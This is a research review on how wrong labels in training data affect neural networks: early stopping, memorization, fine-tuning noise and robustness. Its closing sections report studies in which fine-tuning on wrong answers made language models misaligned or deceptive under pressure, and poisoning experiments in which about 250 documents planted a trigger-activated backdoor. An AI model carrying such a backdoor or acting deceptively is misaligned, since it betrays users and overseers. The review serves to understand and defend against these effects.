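Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a version of this account for a network with one hidden layer. They assume that the inputs fall into K clusters, that every input lies within a small distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre, and that all inputs in a cluster have the same true label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes are at least δ apart. At most a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster are wrong.

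If the network is wide enough, the clusters are tight enough and ρ is at most δ/8, then after a small number of steps the network gives the true label for every input near a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples. The number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of clusters and does not depend on the number of examples.

The proof uses the fact that, near the random starting point, a small change in the weights has almost the same effect on the outputs for all inputs in a cluster. Gradient descent can therefore quickly move the output for a whole cluster, but can only slowly make the outputs for two of its members differ. As a result, the network first fits something close to each cluster's average label. If the labels are 1 and −1 and 20% of them are wrong, a cluster whose true label is 1 has an average label of 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to −1.

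To fit a wrong label, the network has to give very different outputs for two nearly identical inputs. Li and colleagues proved that this requires the weights to move a distance of at least roughly δ/ε₀ from where they started. The closer the inputs are, the farther the weights must move. Fitting only the clean labels requires a much shorter move, which grows with the square root of the number of clusters.

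The cap on ρ is strict. Two classes labelled 1 and −1 are 2 apart, so the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels. Ten evenly spaced classes are 0.22 apart, which lowers the cap to 2.8%. In practice, networks can tolerate more noise. Li and colleagues stopped training a four-layer network early on MNIST and found that it predicted the true digit for nearly all training images, even when they had corrupted half of the labels. The effect was weaker on richer image data.

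The theorem does not require random errors, but its cap applies to each cluster separately, so it gives no guarantee for a cluster whose labels are all wrong.

### How wrong labels take over the gradient

Liu and colleagues showed that the two phases occur even in a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, and they traced the shift between them to a single term, p − y. Each example's contribution to the gradient for a class is proportional to this term, where p is the probability the model gives to the class, and y is 1 if the label names that class and 0 otherwise.

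Suppose a training set has 100 examples with two possible labels, and 40 of them are labelled wrongly. An untrained model gives each label a probability of 0.5, so each example pushes the model toward its given label with a strength of 0.5. The correct examples have a combined strength of 30 and the wrong ones 20, so training moves toward the true rule. Once the model gives the true label a probability of 0.95, each correct example pushes with a strength of 0.05 and each wrong one with 0.95. The totals are now 3 and 38, so the wrong labels dominate the gradient because the model has already learned the right ones. Liu and colleagues proved that, when the number of features is slightly below the number of examples and the two classes are compact enough, the classifier first improves on the mislabelled examples and eventually memorizes all the noisy labels.

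Their remedy, early-learning regularization, adds a term to the loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ × average of log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

Here t is a set of target probabilities computed from the model's earlier outputs, ⟨p, t⟩ measures the current prediction's agreement with t, and λ sets the strength of the term. The extra term falls as agreement rises. For correctly labelled examples, it keeps contributing to the gradient after the cross-entropy gradient has faded, and for mislabelled examples it cancels much of the gradient toward the false label. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped at random, a network trained with plain cross-entropy at first predicted the true class for many mislabelled images and later memorized the false labels. Adding the extra term prevented this memorization. The method relies on the early outputs being mostly right, so it would preserve an error that the model learned in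 its first steps.

Networks do not always fit clean labels before noisy ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 113, computing each update from the whole training set, and the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier than the right ones. On MNIST with 20% noise, the reversal lasted for one pass. The network had fitted 10.8% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the right ones after the first pass, and 5.7% and 48.1% after the second. Liu and Lu attribute the reversal to the smaller group, which they say makes more progress per example when every update includes the whole group. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, which are usual in fine-tuning.

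### Networks that gain nothing from stopping early

In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) found image classifiers that performed best after memorizing the noise, which would not happen if late training only added errors. Their training set contained 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs from CIFAR-10 with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each with a fixed random label of "cat" or "dog". No rule predicts the automobiles' labels, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them. During training, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová recorded the share of automobiles not yet memorized and the error rate on 2,000 new cats and dogs.

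In shallow networks, and in one whose features stayed fixed at their random starting values, error on new cats and dogs fell and then rose as the networks memorized the automobiles, as expected. Larger and deeper networks reached their lowest error after memorizing every automobile, and their error hardly rose during the rest of the 1,500 passes through the data.

Automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a deep network might be able to store their labels without disturbing the rest. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs. The larger, deeper networks again did best after memorizing all the random labels, although some then got slightly worse. With a more usual training recipe (cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and flipped images, and a falling learning rate), all five architectures stayed close to their best error.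 However, the noise rate in this version was only 10%, because one label in five was random and a random choice between two labels is right half the time. They raised the random share to 80% only with the automobiles.

This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Arpit and colleagues, who used smaller networks and randomized up to 80% of the labels on the images they wanted the network to classify. They also saw a hint of the newer result on noisy versions of MNIST, where larger networks did better. Arpit and colleagues suggested that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without interfering with what it has learned from real data. They found no such relationship between network size and performance for random labels on CIFAR-10.

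### The kernel model and its three regimes

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a simpler learner that they could solve exactly, a kernel predictor, to find out when training to the end can be optimal. A kernel predictor adds up the influence of its training examples on a new input, weighting each example by a kernel, which is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. In their model, a share 1 − ε of the labels follows a linear rule and the remaining ε are decided by coin flips.

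When inputs have many dimensions, the kernel splits into two parts. One part, of strength μ₁², compares inputs along every direction and can learn the rule. The other, of strength μ⋆², matters only when the predictor compares a training example with itself. It can absorb an individual label without directly affecting the output for new inputs, much like the private features in the example with ten labels. The balance between the parts is the kernel angle, γ = arctan(μ₁/μ⋆), and it alone decides whether early stopping helps at a given ε. The threshold angle γ_c satisfies

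sin γ_c = (1 − ε) √(2/π)

| Kernel angle | Error on new inputs during training | Best time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Above γ_c | Falls, then rises as the predictor fits the coin flips | Before interpolation |
| Equal to γ_c | Falls until interpolation, to the lowest value that any of these kernels reaches at any time | At interpolation |
| Below γ_c | Falls until interpolation, but ends higher than at γ_c | At interpolation |

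Above the threshold, the part that memorizes individual labels is too weak, so the predictor has to distort the rule to fit the random labels. Below it, this part is so strong that it also memorizes labels that follow the rule, and the predictor learns the rule less well than it could. All three kinds of kernel fit every training label.

The threshold falls as the noise grows, from about 40° when 20% of the labels are random to about 23.5° when half are. For a kernel with an angle of 36°, training should therefore run to the end if at most 26% of the labels are random, and stop early if more are. The number of examples does not change the threshold, but it affects how much early stopping helps. For the 36° kernel, the gains in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's charts are mostly less than a percentage point.

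In the kernel model, early stopping provably need not help even when many labels are unpredictable, but this does not establish the same for deep networks. A kernel is fixed before training, whereas a deep network learns its own features. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how size, architecture and feature learning produce the behaviour they observed. Earlier theoretical work on shallow networks that do learn features found instead that fitting the noise eventually does harm.

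### Memorization, benign overfitting and grokking

A model has memorized a training example when it has fitted a label that no rule it has learned would predict. Benign overfitting describes a fully trained model that has fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and still does well on new inputs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová use a stricter criterion, because such a model can still be worse than it was earlier in training.

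In grokking, a model fits its training set quickly, and its accuracy on new inputs rises only much later. Researchers usually study grokking on data without errors, but Liu and Lu observed it with noisy labels too. They also found that a network can contain a rule that isn't apparent from its outputs. When they trained a network on modular addition with 80% of the labels wrong, its answers to new sums were badly corrupted. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights, which carries the addition rule, the network answered new sums almost perfectly.

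Memorized noise can also affect later training. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it, so even labels that carry no information can change weights that the network later uses for something else.

### Predictions on timing

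A language model has already learned most of the relevant rules when fine-tuning begins, which changes the classifier account in two ways. First, correct answers should produce small gradients and wrong answers large ones from the start, as they do late in a classifier's training. Correct answers in free text still produce some gradient, because their wording differs from what the model would have written. Second, a model that has learned the task well should resist isolated errors. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, trained two image networks further on a single photograph of a deer labeled "cat". The network that had learned from clean data took 99 steps to memorize the label, while the one that had learned from data with 50% noise took two.

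If wrong answers are a scattered minority, the model should therefore continue to answer correctly early in fine-tuning, even on prompts whose target is wrong. Later, it should memorize those targets one by one. Zhang and colleagues' networks began to fit random labels only after several passes through the data, so a fine-tuning run that uses each example once may end before memorization begins. Accuracy should fall less on new prompts from the same task than on the memorized ones, and less still on unrelated prompts.

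If the wrong answers share a pattern, the early phase should be absent. Their effects on the model add up, and in a set made entirely of wrong answers, such as the insecure-code dataset, no correct examples oppose them. The model should learn the pattern from the first steps and apply it to new prompts of the same kind. Stopping early would limit how much the model changes, but it would not separate good learning from bad.

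The benefit of stopping early on the trained task should thus depend on the share of wrong answers, on whether they have anything in common, and on the model. Large models may lose little by training to the end when the noise is mild and scattered. The right moment to stop may also be hard to detect. Baygorrea and Gomes tested a signal computed from the network's predictions alone, which peaks when they are neither uniform nor fully confident. At noise rates up to 40%, stopping at the peak worked about as well as established rules. At 60% and above, the peak came after memorization had begun, and stopping there lost much more accuracy. The signal also did worse than established rules when the errors followed a pattern, with each wrong label being the next digit, because it then peaked within the first two passes through the data.

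Predicting when off-task behaviour will change also requires an extra assumption, that the behaviour follows whatever the model is learning on the task at that moment. If so, scattered slips should change off-task behaviour little at any stage, while a shared harmful pattern should change it early, at about the time the model learns the pattern. Experiments that test a model repeatedly during fine-tuning can check this.

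## Noise added to training data: effects on the trained task and on robustness

### Random errors in BERT's training labels

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, labels text instead of writing it. It therefore resembles the classifiers in the theory, except that it has already been trained on a large amount of text before fine-tuning begins. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) fine-tuned BERT to find names in CoNLL-03, a collection of news stories in which every word has a label such as "person", "place" or "no name". They changed up to 50% of the training labels at random. They tracked the model's progress with the F1 score, which combines the share of the names it marks that are correct with the share of true names it finds.

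Training went through three phases. During fitting, the scores on training and validation data rose quickly. During settling, both stayed almost level for several passes through the data. During memorization, the training score rose again while the validation score fell. In the settling phase, the model gave most mislabelled words their true label, so it matched the wrong labels less often than random guessing would. With 30% of the labels wrong, its validation score in this phase was only 0.9% lower than with no wrong labels. More noise made the settling phase shorter.

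These results match the prediction that a model that has already learned the relevant rules will resist isolated errors. Pretraining was essential, since the same network trained from random weights showed no plateau. An image network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 showed no plateau either, so pretraining alone does not guarantee one.

The mislabelled words also had much larger losses than the others. Tänzer and colleagues stopped training after four passes through the data and split the training examples into two groups by loss alone. The split identified the wrong labels with an F1 score of 94% at 10% noise and 98% at 50%.

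BERT's resistance to isolated examples also keeps it from learning from correct examples when they are rare. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most sentences containing place names, BERT needed about 25 such sentences before it predicted the label "place" at all, and about 100 to predict it well. A consistent error might likewise need a few dozen examples before it affects new inputs, although they did not test this.

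### Errors that people and programs make

Real labelling errors are less random. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) contains six sets of labels for the same 5,885 sentences from CoNLL-03, each with errors from a different source. One set is the original expert labelling, which Tänzer and colleagues had treated as clean. For each set, Merdjanovska and colleagues also made a simulated version by counting how often each true label turned into each wrong one, then introducing errors at those rates in random places. The simulated errors follow the same transition matrix as the real ones but do not depend on the particular input.

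They fine-tuned a larger relative of BERT on each version and tested it on corrected labels. Training on corrected labels gave an F1 score of 94.0.

| Source of the labels | Real errors | F1 score | Simulated errors | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 5.9% | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers, using the right label if anyone gave it | 15.3% | 86.7 | 17.9% | 88.9 |
| Matching against a knowledge base | 31.3% | 70.8 | 39.2% | 74.5 |
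| Crowd workers, by majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 41.3% | 72.4 |
| Hand-written rules and other models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 41.2% | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 47.2% | 68.6 |

The real errors did more harm than the simulated ones in five of the six cases, even though the simulated sets contained slightly more errors. The experts' mistakes lowered the score by 4.2 points, while about the same number of simulated mistakes lowered it by 0.3. A transition matrix therefore leaves out something important about real errors. Annotators make plausible mistakes, such as labelling "Swiss" as a place, and probably repeat them in similar sentences, so the model can learn a mistake as a rule.

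The timing of memorization supports this explanation. Merdjanovska and colleagues extended training to 100 passes over the data and compared the model's answers with both the noisy and the corrected labels. With simulated errors, the model at first agreed more with the corrected labels and memorized the errors much later. With real errors, it agreed more with the noisy labels from the start, as the classifier theory predicts for errors that share a pattern.

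Early stopping therefore helped little. Even when Merdjanovska and colleagues used the test set to pick the best moment to stop, the average score over the six noisy sets rose only from 74.4 to 75.1. Training only on the sentences without errors raised it to 84.7. A developer who suspects systematic errors would gain more from finding them than from stopping training sooner.

### Wrong targets in generative models

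*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) extends these tests to models that write their answers. It fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B to judge whether reviews were positive, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. It introduced three kinds of noise into 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples. Typing and grammatical errors appeared only in the prompt. Label noise replaced the target with the opposite judgement, the answer to another question, or an unrelated French sentence.

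Typing and grammatical errors changed the scores by less than three points in all but one case, and often improved them slightly. Wrong targets lowered the scores much more.

| Task and measure | Model | No noise | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, accuracy | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
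| Questions, F1 | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, BLEU (overlap with a reference) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

When a model always gives its most likely answer, as these models did, the theory predicts few errors with two labels until the noise rate approaches 50%, then a sudden collapse. The review scores of GPT-2 and Qwen2 fall faster as noise increases, but the fall begins well before 50%, partly because of which labels were flipped. GPT-2's score of 75.5% comes from flipping the labels of the reviews with the most influence on the model. When the study flipped 40% of the labels at random, accuracy was 82.3%. If the influential reviews resemble one another, more than half the labels in some group of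 similar reviews may be wrong even when the overall rate is 40%.

Llama-2 was unstable at this noise rate. Three more runs with different random seeds gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The lowest is far below chance, so in that run the model must often have given the opposite judgement or no judgement. The theorems do not rule out such a failure, because they do not guarantee that training finds the best rule.

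Translation fits the theory better. Each wrong target was a different unrelated sentence, so the errors were scattered, and the two stronger models lost only about two points at 40% noise. The wrong answers to questions were also drawn from a large pool, yet they did far more harm. The theory does not obviously explain this difference.

Khan and Misri (2026) compare scattered and consistent errors more directly in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned Laya, a model that picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. Its accuracy was 86.9% with clean labels. Scattered errors (symmetric noise) lowered this by 0.2 points at a 10% rate, 3.4 points at 20% and 8.7 points at 40%. When they changed 20% of the labels to the option most easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than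 twice the drop from symmetric noise at the same rate.

This agrees with the prediction that consistent errors are worse, but Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition only once. They also chose the confusable options based on how clean models answered the test items, which may exaggerate the difference. They did not test a fixed but implausible wrong option, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the errors being consistent and how much from their being plausible.

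In every noisy run, Laya's average confidence fell below its accuracy. The theory predicts this for a flexible model trained with cross-entropy. Part of the effect may come from Laya's training procedure, which adjusts the model's confidence using a held-out sample that also contained wrong labels.

### Changing the loss or limiting the adapter

The theory also supports using a different loss. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) compares the usual cross-entropy loss with −p, the negative of the probability that the model gives to the target. This loss is symmetric and differs only by constants from the mean absolute error that Ghosh and colleagues tested. On a multiple-choice science test, cross-entropy should do better when the training labels are clean, but when a small share of them were wrong, performance collapsed with cross-entropy and held up with −p. The −p loss is more practical for pretrained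 models than it was for image networks trained from scratch, because a pretrained model usually gives the right answer a reasonable probability before fine-tuning begins.

Low-rank adapters might also offer some protection. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) proves that a rank-r correction to a d × k weight matrix cannot produce every possible labelling of more than r(d + k − r) examples. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 32, the limit is 261,120 examples. The insecure-code dataset has 6,000, so the theorem gives no reason to think an adapter couldn't memorize it.

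Steele's other main result is that an adapter first learns the clean pattern, for a time proportional to log(1/η), where η is the noise rate. This assumes that the gradients from wrong labels point in unrelated directions, which is false when the errors share a pattern. The formula predicts a clean phase 2.5 times as long at 10% noise as at 40%, which fits the shorter settling phases that Tänzer and colleagues saw at higher noise rates.

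Results are mixed on how much adapters protect against noisy training data. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) cites earlier work in which limited capacity made models more robust to noisy examples but also hindered learning from clean ones. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, at 40% noise, GPT-2 classified 73.9% of reviews correctly with an adapter and 75.5% with full fine-tuning, so the adapter gave no protection there.

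### Worked solutions with wrong final answers

When training targets are long texts, the share with wrong final answers can be a poor measure of how much noise they contain. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) sorted worked solutions into 22,222 with correct final answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones, then trained separate copies of several models on each set. On mathematics tests, the copies trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the original models.

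If each solution counts as one label, the noise rate in the incorrect set is 100%, and no theorem on random noise would predict an improvement. But the loss is a sum over tokens, and a solution with the wrong final answer may still contain many valid steps. It also shows the model how to work through a problem at length. The two sets are not quite matched, since the incorrect solutions probably come from harder problems on average.

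The effect of errors in training data also depends on their type. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that Havrilla and Iyer found language models tolerate many local slips, such as a single miscalculation, but are highly sensitive to even a few logical errors that spoil every later step. Most of the text around an isolated slip is still useful for training, but a logical error can make the rest of the solution an example of bad reasoning.

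### How a network stores a wrong answer

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined what happens inside a language model when it memorizes wrong answers. They trained small models from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. In 5% of the examples, they replaced the answer with a random number that differed from the true sum in every digit, so the model could not get it by adding.

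They compared the model's answers to the mislabelled sums with both the training label and the true answer. For 3012 + 2473, for example, the training label was 7143 and the true answer is 5485. A model that outputs 7143 has memorized the label, while one that outputs 5485 is applying the general rule, because it never saw that answer during training. Checking against the true answer therefore distinguishes a model that has not yet learned the sum from one that has learned to add but has not yet memorized the exception.

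By step 4,000 the models gave the true answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums. After step 5,000 they gave the true answer less often and the wrong label more often, until they reproduced almost all the wrong labels. Accuracy on new sums stayed close to 100%. Step 5,000 is about 256 passes through the data, far more than a typical fine-tuning run. A large pretrained model may memorize sooner, so this number is no guide to when memorization would begin in practice.

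Du and colleagues then tested whether a trained model skips the addition when it has memorized the wrong label for a sum, or still adds and then replaces the result. They converted the model's internal state at each layer into a predicted first digit. One layer before the end, this digit matched the true answer for about half of the mislabelled sums and the wrong label for about a tenth. In the final layer, it matched the wrong label almost every time. The model had evidently computed at least part of the true answer before replacing it. Given the correct first digit, the model usually completed the rest of the true answer.

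A second task shows that memorization can depend on the general method. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" correctly, a model must first identify the mentor. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model became worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorized, though its ability to answer correctly suffered more. This happened even though a model could store a wrong answer to the whole question without identifying the mentor.

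In the addition model, individual wrong answers appear as small exceptions to existing patterns. For the sum 3536 + 4028, whose training label was 6108 instead of 7564, the activation of the most influential neuron fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards. The neuron's response to other sums became more irregular but kept the same overall shape. Restoring the earlier activations throughout a layer removed much of the memorized information but left the model's ability to add intact.

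This explains how scattered errors can leave the rest of a task almost unharmed. The evidence covers only two artificial tasks and noise rates of 2% to 10%, although a half-billion-parameter model, also trained from scratch, likewise computed answers before replacing them.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found larger internal changes at higher noise rates. It compared how models trained on clean and noisy data internally arrange the same inputs, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. Two models trained on clean data with different random seeds scored at least 0.89. When 40% of the review labels were wrong, Qwen2's final layer scored 0.26 on reviews whose predicted label changed and 0.61 on the rest. The noise had therefore changed the model's processing even where its predictions stayed the same. The changes were greatest in the layers that held the most information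 about the task, while the model's attention to different words changed little.

Language models do not always memorize late in training. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters began to reproduce training text word for word before they reached their best validation scores. The study used ordinary text, which a model can memorize without contradicting anything it has already learned. Still, an improving validation score does not guarantee that a model has memorized nothing.

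### Why fitted noise makes a classifier fragile

Memorized errors can also make a classifier fragile. Paleka and Sanyal define adversarial risk as the share of inputs that have a misclassified point within distance ρ. Their proof shows how much noisy data is enough to raise this risk.

They cover the space of inputs with N small balls, each ρ across. Suppose that a ball contains a mislabelled training example. The classifier has fitted that wrong label, so every other input in the ball with the same true class is within ρ of a mistake. With enough data, a mislabelled example will fall in almost every ball that holds a fair share of the inputs. If the noise rate is η and the number of examples is at least

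m = (8N/η) ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial risk is at least one quarter. For 100 balls, 10% noise and δ = 0.05, about 66,000 examples are enough. Doubling the noise rate halves the requirement.

Images require far more balls because they have so many pixels. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, the theorem requires around 10^784 examples. Paleka and Sanyal prove that no general theorem can bring this down to the size of real datasets. On a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier can fit a number of noisy examples that grows exponentially with the dimension and still be robust almost everywhere. The damage in real networks must therefore also depend on how they label the points between training examples. A network that gives the wrong label to a wide region around each mislabelled example will be much more fragile than one that confines the error to a single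 point.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) warned that an attacker could add wrong labels that leave test accuracy unchanged but make the model easy to fool. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that fitting noise can greatly increase adversarial risk even if the true rule is robust.

Human labelling errors, which were very harmful in the name-finding experiments, reduce robustness less than random errors do. Paleka and Sanyal's networks were almost as robust when annotators' mistakes made about 9% of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong as when the labels were clean. The mistakes tended to fall on unusual images, which have few close neighbours, so they made few other inputs vulnerable. Random errors also put wrong labels next to ordinary inputs.

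### Noise in pretraining

Noise can also affect tasks other than the one with the wrong labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, pretrained image networks on data in which up to 30% of the class labels or captions were wrong. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its features, using clean labels from a new task.

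The new tasks included recognizing flowers, aircraft and satellite images. When the test images came from the same source as the new training images, 5% or 10% noise in pretraining slightly improved accuracy, and more noise reduced it. When the test images were of a different kind, such as sketches after training on photographs, even 5% noise reduced accuracy. *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024) found the same pattern with a second type of network and more image–caption data.

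Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' features, where noise spread the variation between images over more directions and weakened the strongest one. They suggest that a few extra directions help to tell classes apart, while weakening the main direction makes the features transfer less well to unfamiliar images. Their evidence is a correlation across noise rates.

Slight noise can help image generators too. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, trained more than 50 models to produce images from class names or captions. Mismatching up to 7.5% of the image–text pairs made the generated images more varied and more realistic on standard measures, but at higher rates most measures got worse again. The benefit of slight corruption persisted after fine-tuning on clean data for a new purpose. Chen and colleagues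 also show, in a simplified mathematical model, that slight corruption keeps the generator from merely reproducing its training images.

The evidence for language models is less detailed. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied the kind of meaningless text that decoding errors leave in web data. Adding it raised the model's prediction loss by much less than the share of noise in the data, but the model could still perform worse on later tasks. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) cites evidence that noisy text reduces how much knowledge a model can store, and describes language models' tolerance of such noise as underexplored.

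### Scattered damage and a change of character

These side effects extend beyond the mislabeled examples, but they are a different kind of side effect from emergent misalignment. Small changes to the inputs may cause a fragile classifier to call a cat a dog and a ship a truck, and these mistakes are related only in that each input was close to a mislabeled training example. The insecure-code model's answers about money, dinner guests and the future of humanity were more alike, because many of them expressed hostility or disregard for the user's safety.

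The models trained on addition stored each random error as an exception, and in the robustness theorem each error makes only nearby inputs vulnerable. Neither mechanism explains why a network would give harmful answers rather than merely incorrect ones. General damage from noise should also lower accuracy across many tasks, whereas misaligned models can keep most of their capability.

Accuracy and adversarial risk don't distinguish a harmless mistake from a malicious answer, since both count each as one error. The experiments on reviews, questions and translation tested each model only on its own task. Finding out whether scattered errors in the training data also change a model's character would require asking the same models open questions and checking whether their bad answers share a purpose. If noise causes only general damage, the answers should become less accurate or less coherent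 as the noise rate rises, but few should be deliberately harmful.

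## Experiments that vary the share of wrong answers

Several teams have varied the share of wrong answers in a fine-tuning set and then tested the models on other subjects. If a model learns how often to give bad answers and applies that rate to every prompt, the rate of misaligned answers should rise smoothly with the share of wrong answers and never exceed it. Adding correct examples should reduce misalignment or, at worst, leave it unchanged.

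### Mixtures of correct and incorrect advice

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed right and wrong answers in different proportions. One series combined secure with insecure code, and the other combined correct with subtly wrong health advice. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong. In the code series, it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure, and even then it was mild. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because models trained on code tend to answer unrelated questions with code, which the judge does not count as misaligned.

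In both series, the misalignment score stayed at zero over a range of noise rates before it rose. A model that applied its training error rate everywhere would have given a few bad answers even at the lowest noise rates. Wang and colleagues also tracked an internal feature of GPT-4o that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature artificially makes the model misaligned. The feature's activity rose substantially with as little as 5% wrong answers, while the score was still zero. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a small share of wrong answers has not changed the model.

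Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a larger version of this experiment, also with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples per set. They covered code, finance, health and law, and made 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct. Finance, health and law each had one series with obvious errors and one with subtle errors, while code had only obvious ones. They trained the model three times in each of the resulting 35 settings.

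The paper contradicts itself on what happens when 10–25% of the answers are wrong. The abstract reports that performance on the trained subject drops dramatically and moral alignment does not suffer, the results section calls both effects insignificant, and the discussion reports that dangerous and misaligned answers increase by an order of magnitude. The charts are the best guide because they plot the measurements. They show performance on the trained subject dropping steeply once more than half of the answers are wrong. Misalignment becomes noticeable only above 75% wrong answers for finance, health and law, and does not appear in the code mixtures.

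Noisy-label theory predicts roughly this shape for a model that always gives its most likely answer, which is how Ouyang and colleagues ran theirs. That setting may also explain why they needed so much more incorrect health advice than Wang and colleagues, who sampled their models' answers and so could also detect less likely ones.

In the charts, the point for 100% correct answers is the original GPT-4o, not a model fine-tuned on correct answers. Any difference between this point and the one for 90% could therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the wrong answers.

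### Dishonesty after 1% wrong advice

Other measures change with much smaller amounts of wrong data. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added wrong medical advice to about 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples and tested two small open-weight models for honesty. Their main test, MASK, establishes what a model believes with a direct factual question, then puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, such as selling a product it knows contains harmful substances.

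When the added advice amounted to 1% of the ordinary data, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell 25% from its level before fine-tuning, which left it more than 30% below the score of a control model trained on the ordinary data alone. The score of Llama-3.1-8B fell only 8%.

Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, which measures how often a model's written reasoning agrees with its beliefs but its final answer contradicts them. The table gives the percentage of such cases.

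| Wrong medical advice, relative to ordinary data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.9 | 21.7 |
| None (control) | 25.7 | 18.9 |
| 2% | – | 22.8 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 25.0 |
| 10% | 26.0 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 23.5 | 26.3 |
| 30% | 30.6 | – |
| 50% | 26.7 | – |

Qwen's rate climbs and then levels off, while Llama's shows no clear trend. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 items, so Qwen's rise at 2% amounts to seven more deceptive answers and could easily be due to chance. The MASK result is stronger evidence for an effect at very low shares of wrong answers, but it also differs greatly between the two models.

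These findings are largely compatible with GPT-4o's score of zero at 5% wrong answers. Wang and colleagues used a strict definition of misalignment, and the original GPT-4o almost never gives answers that meet it. Hu and colleagues pressured their models to lie, and the models already deceived in a fifth to a quarter of cases before fine-tuning. A small change in disposition will alter more answers when many are near the borderline. General damage is an unlikely cause, because test scores in knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed.

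### Share or number

These experiments do not show whether the share or the number of wrong answers matters, because one per cent of 10,000 examples is also 100 examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. In each training set, they included a few documents that trained the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

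At every size, 250 such documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. For Llama, success depended on the number of bad examples and hardly at all on whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

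Noisy-label theory can explain why learning to respond badly to a trigger takes a certain number of bad examples, however much other data surrounds them. The overall noise rate is tiny, but nearly every prompt that contains the trigger has a bad target. Clean examples lack the trigger, so they provide no evidence against the rule that links it to bad outputs.

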